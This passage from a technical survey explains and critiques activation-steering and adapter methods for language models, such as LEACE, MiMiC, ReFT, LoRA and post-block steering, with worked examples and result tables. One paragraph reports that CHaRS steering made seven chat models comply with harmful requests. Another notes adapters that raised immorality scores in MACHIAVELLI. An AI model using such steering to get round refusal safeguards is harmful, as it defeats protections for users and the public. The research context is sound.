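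Singh and colleagues compared the edits on the biographies. They used a small neural network, 96.8% accurate at predicting gender, to choose which activations to move from "male" to "female", then trained a linear classifier to predict professions. Each cell gives the gap between men and women, followed by the accuracy.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.143 / 78.6% |
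| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.133 / 79.5% |
| Mean shift | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.139 / 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 / 78.5% | 0.070 / 66.0% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

LEACE and the mean shift performed almost identically, as expected, since both only equalise means. Matching covariances helped considerably, particularly in BERT and Llama 2. It also broke up clusters of same-gender biographies. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the level expected by chance because 52% of the biographies are of men.

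Matching covariances made little difference in a second experiment, which tested sentiment classification on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. The researchers varied the share of African-American English tweets that were positive. Without an edit, the classifier became more biased as the association between dialect and sentiment grew. Both edits removed this dependence about equally well, but accuracy after the edit fell from 75.1% when dialect and sentiment were unrelated to 63.5% when 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive. This resembles the conflict that He and colleagues describe, since hiding an attribute closely tied to the task also removes much of the information the classifier needs.

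For text generation, the researchers edited the last hidden layer of GPT-2 Large whenever its activation was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the mean shift and 0.29 with MiMiC, while perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. DExperts, which trains extra models to guide generation, had both lower toxicity (0.21) and lower perplexity (27.2) than either map. The affine maps may have done worse because the researchers fitted them to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every generation step.

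### Switching concepts

Mean shifts and MiMiC need a way to identify which activations belong to the source class. Gaintseva and colleagues instead look for one affine map that they can apply to every activation and, in many cases, merge into the model's weights.

Directional removal is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. In that case, μ = 0 and Σ = I, so centring and whitening do nothing. P becomes uuᵀ, where u is the difference in means rescaled to length 1, and LEACE reduces to h − (h·u)u. On other data, directional removal changes the activations more than necessary.

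To swap two concepts instead of erasing one, they keep the covariance between the activations and the label z but reverse its sign. The smallest affine change that does this subtracts twice as much as LEACE:

f(h) = h − 2Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

They call it LEACE-Switch, and on centred, whitened data it is the reflection from the previous section. In the toy example, LEACE moves the first coordinate from 0.5 to 1, so LEACE-Switch moves it twice as far, to 1.5. The table compares all four edits:

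| Edit | Activations it changes | Source mean (0, 1) becomes | Target mean (2, 1) becomes | h becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | All | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| LEACE-Switch | All | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 3) |
| Mean shift | Source only | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.5, 3) |
| MiMiC | Source only | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |

LEACE-Switch assumes that every example belongs to one of the two classes and that the user wants to swap them in both directions. Both assumptions are false if the user wants a model to produce motorcycles when asked for horses. Most prompts are about neither horses nor motorcycles, and requests for motorcycles should still produce motorcycles.

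MidSteer (minimal disturbance steering) drops both assumptions by giving each concept its own label. Let c₁ be the covariance of the activations with the source label and c₂ their covariance with the target label. Each is a vector pointing from the overall mean towards the mean of that concept's examples. MidSteer requires the edited activations to have covariance c₂ with the source label. For one pair of concepts, the smallest change is

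f(h) = h + [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁] (c₂ − c₁)

The fraction measures how much of the source concept is in h, and the edit replaces that amount with the same amount of the target concept. If c₂ is zero, MidSteer is the same as LEACE. If every example belongs to exactly one of the two classes, then c₂ = −c₁ and MidSteer is the same as LEACE-Switch. It would therefore also send the toy activation to (1.5, 3), and would still turn the target class into the source class.

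The other examples in the dataset let MidSteer map the source concept to the target without also mapping the target to the source. Suppose that the activations are centred and whitened, and that horses and motorcycles are equally rare, with means at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The formula becomes f(h₁, h₂) = (0, h₁ + h₂), which sends horses to (0, 3) and leaves motorcycles where they are. A reflection that swaps the two would send motorcycles to (3, 0). MidSteer leaves the target's mean unchanged only if the two concepts point in perpendicular directions after whitening. It also affects anything that resembles the source, so a cow at (1, 0) would move to (0, 1).

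Gaintseva and colleagues tested the horse-to-motorcycle switch on SDXL, an image generator, using 80 prompt templates with 10 random seeds each. They scored the images with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description.

| Edit | Horse prompts: horse score | Horse prompts: motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts: horse score | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
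| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles alone. Images of cows also changed less with MidSteer than with reflection, although images of legislators changed slightly more.

The results for abstract concepts were weaker. When the researchers switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while LEACE-Switch reached 0.344 at best and reflection barely helped. Helpfulness stayed at 0.117, so the edit suppressed the source concept without increasing the target one. The best result also needed a strength of 5, although in theory a strength of 1 makes the full switch. In SDXL, switching violence to peace at strength 5 cut the violence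 score from 99.6 to 6.0 with MidSteer and to 20.8 with reflection. However, reflection raised the peace score to 96.5, compared with 94.0 for MidSteer, and distorted the images less.

### One coordinate at a time

Covariance matrices take a lot of data to estimate. At a width of 4,096, each has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A sample of 2,000 texts gives an estimate with no variance in more than half the dimensions, so the inverse in MiMiC's formula doesn't exist. Small errors also matter, because whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance. Singh and colleagues compressed Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions before fitting their maps. LEACE and MidSteer need less labelled data because they use one covariance matrix for all activations, and unlabelled text is enough to estimate it. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 examples for that matrix and only 1,000 for the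 concept vectors.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid the problem by ignoring correlations. Their method, Linear-AcT, fits a separate map ωa + β to each coordinate a, so it needs only 2d numbers. In one dimension, optimal transport never changes the order of the points. They therefore sort the n source values and the n target values, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a line through the pairs by least squares. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the sorted values and m_a and m_b for their means,

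ω = Σ (aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ (aᵢ − m_a)²

β = m_b − ω m_a

(The paper prints the target values in the denominator, but minimising the squared error requires the source values.) For the toy classes this gives slopes of 2 and ½, as in MiMiC, because the coordinates are uncorrelated. The two methods differ when the coordinates are correlated. If both classes had a variance of 2 in each coordinate, but a covariance of 1 in the source and −1 in the target, Linear-AcT would only shift the cloud, whereas MiMiC would also squeeze it along one diagonal and stretch it along the other.

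Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order, as in concept scrubbing. They replace each activation h with (1 − λ)h + λf(h), where f is the transport map and λ sets the strength, so λ = 1 applies the full map. When suppressing a concept, they also leave a coordinate unchanged if its value falls outside the range of the source data, where the fitted line is least reliable.

The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations (lower is better) and the percentage of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly. Inference-time intervention used probe directions in this comparison.

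| Edit | Toxic: Gemma-2-2B | Toxic: Llama-3-8B | Truthful: Gemma-2-2B | Truthful: Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.17 | 5.80 | 21.1 | 25.5 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.74 | 1.60 | 24.5 | 30.1 |
| Mean shift | 0.54 | 1.38 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 1.35 | 26.0 | 33.2 |

Rescaling the coordinates barely improved on the mean shift for toxicity, and improved truthfulness by less than one percentage point. Its main advantage was that its best strength was easier to predict. In tests of steering Gemma to write about seven chosen concepts, Linear-AcT worked best at λ ≈ 1, as the theory predicts, and the median judged probability that a text contained the concept was 87%. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5. Inference-time intervention did about as well as Linear-AcT, but at a strength of about 5, which differed from its best strengths for toxicity.

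### Concepts with several clusters

Everything so far treats each class as a single cloud. Toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity, and their activations may lie in different places. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, propose a method for such concepts, CHaRS. It sorts the source and target activations into clusters and uses optimal transport to decide how much of each source cluster to send to each target cluster. Source cluster i then gets a displacement Dᵢ, from its own centre to the weighted average of the centres it is sent to. The edit mixes these displacements:

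f(h) = h + α Σ wᵢ(h) Dᵢ

The weights wᵢ(h) sum to 1 and favour the clusters nearest to h. Because they depend on h, the map as a whole is not affine. In theory each pair of clusters should have its own version of MiMiC, but the covariance estimates would be too noisy, so the method only shifts activations. Fitting a separate variance for each coordinate in each cluster didn't help, possibly because there was too little data.

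The first experiment tested whether CHaRS could make seven chat models comply with harmful requests. CHaRS beat plain addition on all seven, by 1 to 7 percentage points. On Gemma-2-9B it succeeded on 102 of 104 test prompts, against 95 for addition. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because for at least one model the reported score is the best from a search over the number of clusters. CHaRS also produced a smaller share of toxic continuations than Linear-AcT in all three models tested for toxicity (1.23% against 1.93% in Llama-3-8B, for example). The toxicity comparison did not include the mean shift, although the mean shift had matched Linear-AcT in the earlier tests.

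Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, made that comparison and found that CHaRS behaves almost exactly like a mean shift. Part of the reason is that the clusters' displacements, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference in means, however the transport plan pairs the clusters. Suppose that three quarters of the toxic activations are insults, which move by (1, 0), and one quarter are threats, which move by (5, 0). The average is (2, 0), the same as the plain steering vector. CHaRS can differ from that vector only for activations whose cluster weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the released code for toxicity, the weights stay close to the cluster sizes. The clusters are built from averages over whole texts, which lie close together and far from any single token, so every token is about equally far from all the clusters.

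Makarov ran the original code on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B and compared it with a mean shift at every layer. The two were equivalent in all eight tests, to within 10% on toxicity and 2% on perplexity. Makarov did not test the larger models for which Abdullaev and colleagues reported their biggest gains on toxicity.

Clusters can help when each token follows mainly its nearest ones. Makarov fitted 32 clusters to individual tokens and weighted them this way. At a strength of 3, this left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the mean shift in Gemma and 51 to 61% less in Granite, and at equal toxicity the text was slightly more fluent. The gain also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers in Granite, but with only one of them in Gemma. Some of the gain may come from finding a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently, because a control that used the same clusters but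 gave every token nearly the same push still left about 30% less toxicity than the mean shift.

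## Low-rank edits and weight adapters

The affine maps so far are derived from conditions on the activations, such as equal class means, without considering the model's later output. Representation finetuning (ReFT) also uses an affine map, but learns its parameters from example outputs, as BiPO does for a single vector. To keep the edit small, ReFT changes the activation only within an r-dimensional subspace.

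### LoReFT

The main version, LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), grew out of an experiment for locating a concept inside a model. Researchers run the model on two inputs, record activations h and s at the same place, and copy part of s into h:

h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

R is an r × d matrix whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Rh is a list of r numbers, the coordinates of h along those rows. The formula overwrites these coordinates with the ones from s and leaves the rest of h alone. If the output then changes as though only the concept had changed, the concept probably lies in that subspace. *ReFT* (2024) turns the experiment into a method of control by learning the new coordinates instead of copying them:

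f(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R determines which coordinates the edit overwrites. W, another r × d matrix, and b, a list of r numbers, compute their new values from the whole of h. Together they have 2rd + r entries, or 32,772 for d = 4,096 and r = 4, about eight times as many as a steering vector. (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the count as 2rd + 1, which is right only for r = 1.)

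In the toy example, R = (1, 0) selects the first coordinate. For h = (0.5, 3), with W = (2, 0) and b = 2, the new value of that coordinate is 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3. The second coordinate stays the same, so the result is (3, 3). MiMiC gives the same first coordinate but also lowers the second from 3 to 2. The low-rank edit would need r = 2 to match this.

Many of the earlier edits are LoReFT with r = 1 and particular values of W and b. All of these use R = (1, 0):

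| Edit | W | b | h becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding v | (1, 0) | 2 | (2.5, 3) |
| Removal | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 3) |
| Reflection | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−0.5, 3) |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 3) |
| LEACE-Switch | (−1, 0) | 2 | (1.5, 3) |
| The LoReFT edit above | (2, 0) | 2 | (3, 3) |

In every row, the new coordinate is either constant or depends only on the old one, but W can also make it depend on other directions. LEACE does this in the variant with correlated coordinates, where W = (0, ½) and b = ½.

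### DiReFT

DiReFT (direct ReFT) drops the right-angle constraint and the subtraction of Rh, which makes training faster:

f(h) = h + B(Ah + b)

Here A is an r × d matrix and B is a d × r matrix, both unconstrained. In the toy example, A = (1, 0), B = (1, 0)ᵀ and b = 2 again give (3, 3).

LoReFT and DiReFT describe the same set of maps, although *ReFT* presents DiReFT as a simplified LoReFT that trades some performance for efficiency. Any LoReFT edit is a DiReFT edit with B = Rᵀ and A = W − R. Conversely, any DiReFT edit can be written as a LoReFT edit by choosing R so that its rows form an orthonormal basis for a space that contains the columns of B. Then B = RᵀM, where M = RB, and the edit equals LoReFT with W = MA + R and with Mb in place of b. Any difference in results must therefore come from training or from where researchers place the edits.

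### Training and results

ReFT leaves the model's own weights frozen and trains the edit on the usual next-token loss. A researcher who wants formal answers, for example, collects questions x with formal answers y and adjusts R, W and b to minimise

−Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, with the edit)

For classification tasks, the method trains a small output layer at the same time.

LoReFT edits only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. For instruction following, editing five tokens at each end worked best. The extra computation therefore doesn't grow with the length of the prompt or the answer, and the edit affects the generated text only through attention to the edited positions. Contrastive activation addition instead edits every generated token.

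*ReFT* compares both versions with LoRA, a common and efficient way to fine-tune weights (explained below). The first four rows show average accuracy, and the last shows how often GPT-4 rated the model's answer above an older OpenAI model's.

| Task | Model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense, eight tests | LLaMA 7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| Commonsense, eight tests | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
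| Arithmetic, four tests | LLaMA 7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Arithmetic, four tests | LLaMA 13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 |
| Following instructions | Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

On LLaMA 7B, LoReFT trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. At rank 8 and width 4,096, one LoReFT edit has 65,544 parameters, about the same as the 65,536 in one LoRA update to a square matrix. LoReFT trains fewer parameters overall because it makes one edit per layer, whereas LoRA usually changes several matrices in each layer, often at a higher rank.

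LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The paper suggests that an edit to the prompt's activations loses influence as the output gets longer. Differences in what the formulas can express can't explain the small gap between LoReFT and DiReFT. For the commonsense and arithmetic tests, the hyperparameter search selected all 32 layers of LLaMA 7B at rank 8 for LoReFT, but only eight layers at rank 16 for DiReFT.

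### ReFT-r1

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, designed ReFT-r1 to learn one direction that both detects a concept and produces it. It has a single vector w of length 1, and gives each token i in a text the score

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵀhᵢ)

During training, ReFT-r1 averages the k highest scores in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every activation. The loss is the edited model's next-token loss plus λ times the sum of the remaining scores. If four tokens score 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and k = 2, the method adds 2w to every activation and the penalty is 0.5λ. Because the scores determine how much of w is added, the edit can make text about the concept more probable only if w also produces positive scores on that text. The penalty discourages positive scores on every token.

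Wu and colleagues trained each vector on 144 examples, half without the concept. After training, they discarded the scores and added αw. Despite its name, ReFT-r1 is therefore a translation when in use. It uses d parameters instead of the 2d + 1 in a rank-one LoReFT edit. In their tests, ReFT-r1 steered better than difference-in-means but worse than LoReFT.

### LoRA

*LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, changes weights instead of activations. Suppose that a layer maps its input x to W₀x + b₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains a product of two thin matrices beside it:

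(W₀ + BA)x + b₀

If W₀ is d_out × d_in, then A is r × d_in and B is d_out × r. A rank-8 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains about 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix contains. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the GPU memory for training by a factor of three. After training, one can add BA to W₀ permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Older adapters inserted extra layers, which slowed the model down.

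LoRA adds B(Ax) to a layer's output, where A maps the input x to r numbers and B maps those numbers to a shift in the output. DiReFT has the same form, except that it computes the shift from the activation it edits.

### Training an adapter to imitate steering

Zou and colleagues use LoRA adapters to reproduce activations steered by adding what they call a contrast vector. To compute this vector, they run each input twice more, once with an instruction such as "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and take the difference between the two activations. The vector is more effective than a fixed one because it is specific to the input, but it more than triples the computation for every answer.

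Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) pays this cost during training instead. Let h(x) be the original model's activation on an input with a neutral instruction, h(x⁺) and h(x⁻) its activations on the same input with the two opposed instructions, and h′(x) the activation of the model with adapters. LoRRA trains the adapters to minimise

‖h′(x) − [h(x) + α(h(x⁺) − h(x⁻))]‖

summed over the chosen layers and counting only tokens in the response. In the toy example, if the contrast is (2, 0) and α = 1, the adapted model should produce (2.5, 3) where the original produced (0.5, 3). The adapters sit on the attention weights, and the training text is a general set of instructions and responses. Wehner and colleagues describe the target as the first principal component of the activation differences. In the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, a fixed vector of that kind is an optional extra term.

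These are the percentages of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions that two Llama 2 chat models answered correctly:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Fixed vector (PCA) | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

LoRRA kept about two-thirds of the contrast vector's gain with almost no extra computation per answer. Since the training data had nothing to do with TruthfulQA, the adapters probably learned something more general than the answers to the test. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that measures unethical choices, adapters trained against immorality and power-seeking lowered the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while game reward fell only from 19.5 to 19.4. Adapters trained in the opposite direction raised the immorality score to 110.0.

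### When an activation edit is a weight edit

LoRRA only approximates a steered model, but some activation edits have exact equivalents in the weights. The simplest is the addition of a constant vector:

(W₀x + b₀) + αv = W₀x + (b₀ + αv)

The right-hand side is the same layer with a different bias. The last matrix of each MLP, the down-projection, writes into the residual stream, so adding αv to its bias has exactly the same effect as adding αv to the residual stream after that layer. If the model has no biases there, as in Llama, we can add them.

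A fixed projection can also go into the weights. Removing the component along a unit vector u from a layer's output gives

(I − uuᵀ)(W₀x + b₀) = (W₀ − uuᵀW₀)x + (b₀ − uuᵀb₀)

If W₀ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and u = (1, 0), the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (3, 4). Keeping u out of the whole residual stream requires changing the token vectors and every matrix that writes into the stream, which gives the same result as projecting after every update. Editing a single layer's output matrix can't reproduce the effect of projecting the stream at that layer, because content written earlier bypasses the matrix through the residual connection.

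More generally, any affine edit to a linear layer's output can be merged into that layer's weights and bias. A DiReFT edit of the output changes W₀ by BAW₀, which has rank at most r, and also changes the bias. But a LoRA update to a layer can't always be rewritten as an edit to its output. The down-projection in LLaMA 7B turns 11,008 numbers into 4,096, so much of the variation in its input never reaches its output, where an edit could use it. A LoRA update can use that variation because it acts on the input. By contrast, an edit to the residual stream can use and change content that was already in the stream and that the down-projection never receives.

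These equivalences also hold only if the edit is the same at every position. A changed bias acts on every token, whereas LoReFT edits only parts of the prompt and contrastive activation addition starts after the prompt. *ReFT* treats its edits separately from weight updates mainly on the grounds that the usual frameworks for weight updates don't account for position in the text.

### One formula for three kinds of edit

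Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors into one affine formula:

output = (W₀ + m₁ΔW)x + (b₀ + m₂Δb)

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each change. Fine-tuning normally fixes them at 1, but here one can vary them to strengthen, weaken or reverse a weight update, as with a steering vector. The last column gives the number of trainable parameters for a layer with 10,000 inputs, 4,000 outputs and r = 4.

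| Kind of edit | Parts that change | Shift in the output | Example count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local weight fine-tuning | ΔW and Δb | m(ΔWx + Δb) | 40,004,000 |
| LoRA | ΔW = BA | mBAx | 56,000 |
| Steering vector | Δb | mΔb | 4,000 |

Algebraically related methods can still behave differently, so Xu and colleagues compared weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 14. They trained the weight updates and LoRA on the down-projection and added the vectors to the residual stream. The tasks were a classification test on psychopathy, open questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from *AxBench*.

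For each question q, they used one answer that shows the concept, A₊, and one that shows its opposite, A₋. They assumed that the probability of each answer is the probability of doing the task properly (utility) times the probability of choosing that side (preference). With P₊ and P₋ for the probabilities of the two answers, this gives

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

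Suppose an edit changes P₊ from 0.03 to 0.009 and P₋ from 0.01 to 0.001. The ratio P₊/P₋ rises from 3 to 9, so preference for the concept doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. But utility falls from −3.18 to −4.60, because both sensible answers have become less likely.

All three kinds of edit produced similar curves as m moved away from zero. Preference changed linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on both sides before settling at a low level. Increasing the strength of LoRA or fine-tuned weights therefore involves the same trade-off as increasing the strength of a steering vector.

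The utility measure has a weakness. It counts only two particular answers as success, so it also falls if the edit makes the model write a different but equally good answer. Ratings of the written answers provide a useful check. These are the average scores on the *AxBench* concepts, from 0 to 2, for a measure that combines the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency:

| Training objective | Gemma: weights | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: weights | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
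| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token loss | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

RePS is the objective from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, and SPLIT is the new one from Xu and colleagues. With L₊ = −log P₊ and L₋ = −log P₋, SPLIT minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ ReLU(θ − (L₋ − L₊))

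The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The third pushes the preference log-odds up until they reach a margin θ.

The choice of objective made more difference than the kind of edit on Gemma, and on Qwen the vectors did at least as well as the much larger weight updates. Difference-in-means vectors scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, so their weaker results are due more to how researchers found the vector than to the limits of adding a vector. The test has just 80 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

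### The manifold explanation

Xu and colleagues explain the curves with two assumptions. First, inputs the model handles well produce activations on or near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in activation space. Second, later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from this surface, and this unreliability causes most of the damage from steering. A small push keeps the activation on or near the surface, while a large one moves it into a region that the later layers were rarely trained on.

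They represent the loss of reliability by a factor between 0 and 1. For positive m it is

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)² / L]^(−p)

where m₊ is the strength at which the line of edited activations meets the surface, L sets how far the activation can move before D drops, and p sets how fast it drops. Negative m has its own three constants. The two curves are then

preference log-odds = (cm + β)D(m) + k

utility log-odds = β′D(m) + k′

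where c measures how far the edit moves the activation along the preference direction, and β, β′, k and k′ are constants. Utility has no cm term because they assume that the edit doesn't move the activation along the utility direction.

With m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, and with c = β′ = 1 and the other constants zero, the formulas give these values:

| m | Preference | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
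| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Preference is nearly linear at first, but eventually the loss of reliability outweighs the push towards the concept.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. This is weak evidence for a manifold, because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, enough to fit many smooth curves, and the researchers never measured the distance from an activation to the surface. Their second assumption is that reliability falls as m moves away from zero, but in the formula it peaks at m₊. They found that a small push sometimes raised utility, so the formula may be more accurate than the assumption.

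The fall in utility can be explained without a manifold. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a strong enough push gives one token nearly all the probability, leaving little for the words of sensible answers. But that model also predicts that the log-odds between two single-token answers keep changing linearly as the push grows. In real models they level off, which suggests that the later layers respond differently to large pushes, whether or not a manifold is the reason.

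### Small changes to weights and activations

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, examine where the equivalence ends. They compare a small change in an MLP's input with a small change in its weights. For a simple MLP that computes W_out φ(W_in h), where φ is a non-linear function, let a = W_in h and let ⊙ stand for multiplication entry by entry. To first order, meaning that squared and higher terms are small enough to ignore, the output changes by

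editing the input: W_out[φ′(a) ⊙ (W_in Δh)]

editing the weights: W_out[φ′(a) ⊙ (ΔW_in h)] + ΔW_out φ(a)

The terms in square brackets match if W_in Δh = ΔW_in h. In one dimension, with φ = ReLU, W_in = 1, W_out = 2 and h = 3, raising W_in by 0.1 and raising h by 0.3 both increase the output by 0.6. But for h = 6, the same weight change adds 1.2, while the same shift still adds 0.6. To match the weight change on every input, the shift must depend on h, as in ReFT.

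Editing the MLP's input has no counterpart to the last term, which comes from changing W_out, but editing its output can supply that term. The same difference exists for the gated MLPs in most current models, where input edits also match weight changes less closely. A gated MLP has two input matrices, and a single Δh has to reproduce the changes to both. Each matrix also has many more rows than columns, so most changes to its output cannot be produced by any Δh. Adila and colleagues find the W_out difference for gated MLPs but describe it as the only one.

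### Editing after the whole block

An edit to the MLP's output still misses the content that bypasses the MLP. In a small Llama model, the size of the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% of the size of the whole layer's output. Adila and colleagues therefore edit the residual stream after the whole layer, or block, which they call post-block steering:

f(h) = h + Bφ(Ah)

They use both a linear version, without φ, and a non-linear one. The post-block edit can use everything in the residual stream, including information that an edit reading only the MLP's output would miss because that output doesn't depend on it. For example, if the MLP outputs zero, a linear edit of its output does nothing.

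Post-block steering can't reproduce every edit to the MLP's output, because it receives only the sum of that output and what was already in the residual stream. If the two occupy separate subspaces, a matrix can isolate the MLP's output, and steering can reproduce the edit exactly. Otherwise there is usually some error. Adila and colleagues prove that the error is small when inputs with similar MLP outputs also have similar sums.

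They trained post-block edits in every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six tasks, covering commonsense, mathematics and long nested lists. Average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, and the edits had about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model has in total. The table gives the average gap from full fine-tuning for three of the models. All the edits shown are linear, and LoRA has about ten times as many trainable parameters as rank-8 post-block steering.

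| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block, rank 8 | Post-block, one vector per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

Post-block steering beat LoRA in the two smallest models but not in Qwen3-4B, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms LoRA is too strong. One trained vector per layer, totaling about 0.003% of the model's parameter count, came within five points of full fine-tuning.

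The large gap between ReFT and post-block steering is puzzling because ReFT also edits the residual stream after the block, and in this comparison it did so in every layer at the same rank. The linear post-block edit is DiReFT without the constant b, so LoReFT can express all the same maps. The site and the formula therefore can't explain the gap. It might come from the choice of token positions, since ReFT edits only parts of the prompt, or from ReFT's constraint on R, which may make training harder.

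The gap disappeared in a test of instruction following on Llama 3.1 8B. Linear post-block steering won 11.00% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, ReFT in all layers won 10.96%, and full fine-tuning won 11.49%, with standard errors of about half a point. Post-block steering also worked with reinforcement learning, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from the correctness of its own answers. The linear version reached 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

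### What each update cannot express

In a simplified block, the output is x + W_out F(x), where x is the content that bypasses the MLP and F(x) is the MLP's non-linear part. Fine-tuning W_out changes the weight on F(x) but leaves x unchanged. A linear post-block edit multiplies the whole sum, so it changes x and F(x) together. Using both methods allows almost any combination of x and F(x).

Suppose a one-dimensional block computes x + ReLU(x) and the target is |x|, which equals −x + 2 ReLU(x).

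| Update | Outputs it can produce | Slope for negative x | Slope for positive x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | −x + 2 ReLU(x) | −1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | x + s ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 + s |
| Post-block edit | t[x + ReLU(x)] | t | 2t |
| Both | t[x + s ReLU(x)] | t | t(1 + s) |

Fine-tuning can't change the slope for negative x. The post-block edit can, but the slope for positive x is then always twice as large. Combining the two with t = −1 and s = −2 produces |x| exactly. These limits are less strict in a full model, where other layers can compensate and x and F(x) may occupy different dimensions.

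### Training both together

Adila and colleagues found that simply training a LoRA update and a post-block edit together brought little benefit. Early in training, both reduce the same errors and tend to write into the same directions. Their solution, orthogonality-constrained joint adaptation, forces the two apart. If the columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the directions that LoRA writes to, and B is now the output matrix of the post-block edit, they replace B with

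B − VVᵀB

The constraint improved accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and task, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one.

The paper reports that joint adaptation gains up to 3.8 points over either method alone. This figure matches the result for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. However, the post-block edit alone scored 86.2%, so the gain over the better single method was 2.3 points. The joint method also trains nearly twice as many parameters as rank-8 LoRA. A fairer comparison is with rank-16 LoRA, which trains slightly more parameters than the joint method and scored 88.4%. Across the nine combinations, joint adaptation beat rank-16 LoRA in five, tied in one and lost in three, including a five-point loss on Winogrande, a commonsense test. The two kinds of update can express different functions,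 but these results provide little evidence that combining them is better than using LoRA alone with the same number of parameters.

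## Non-linear and input-dependent maps

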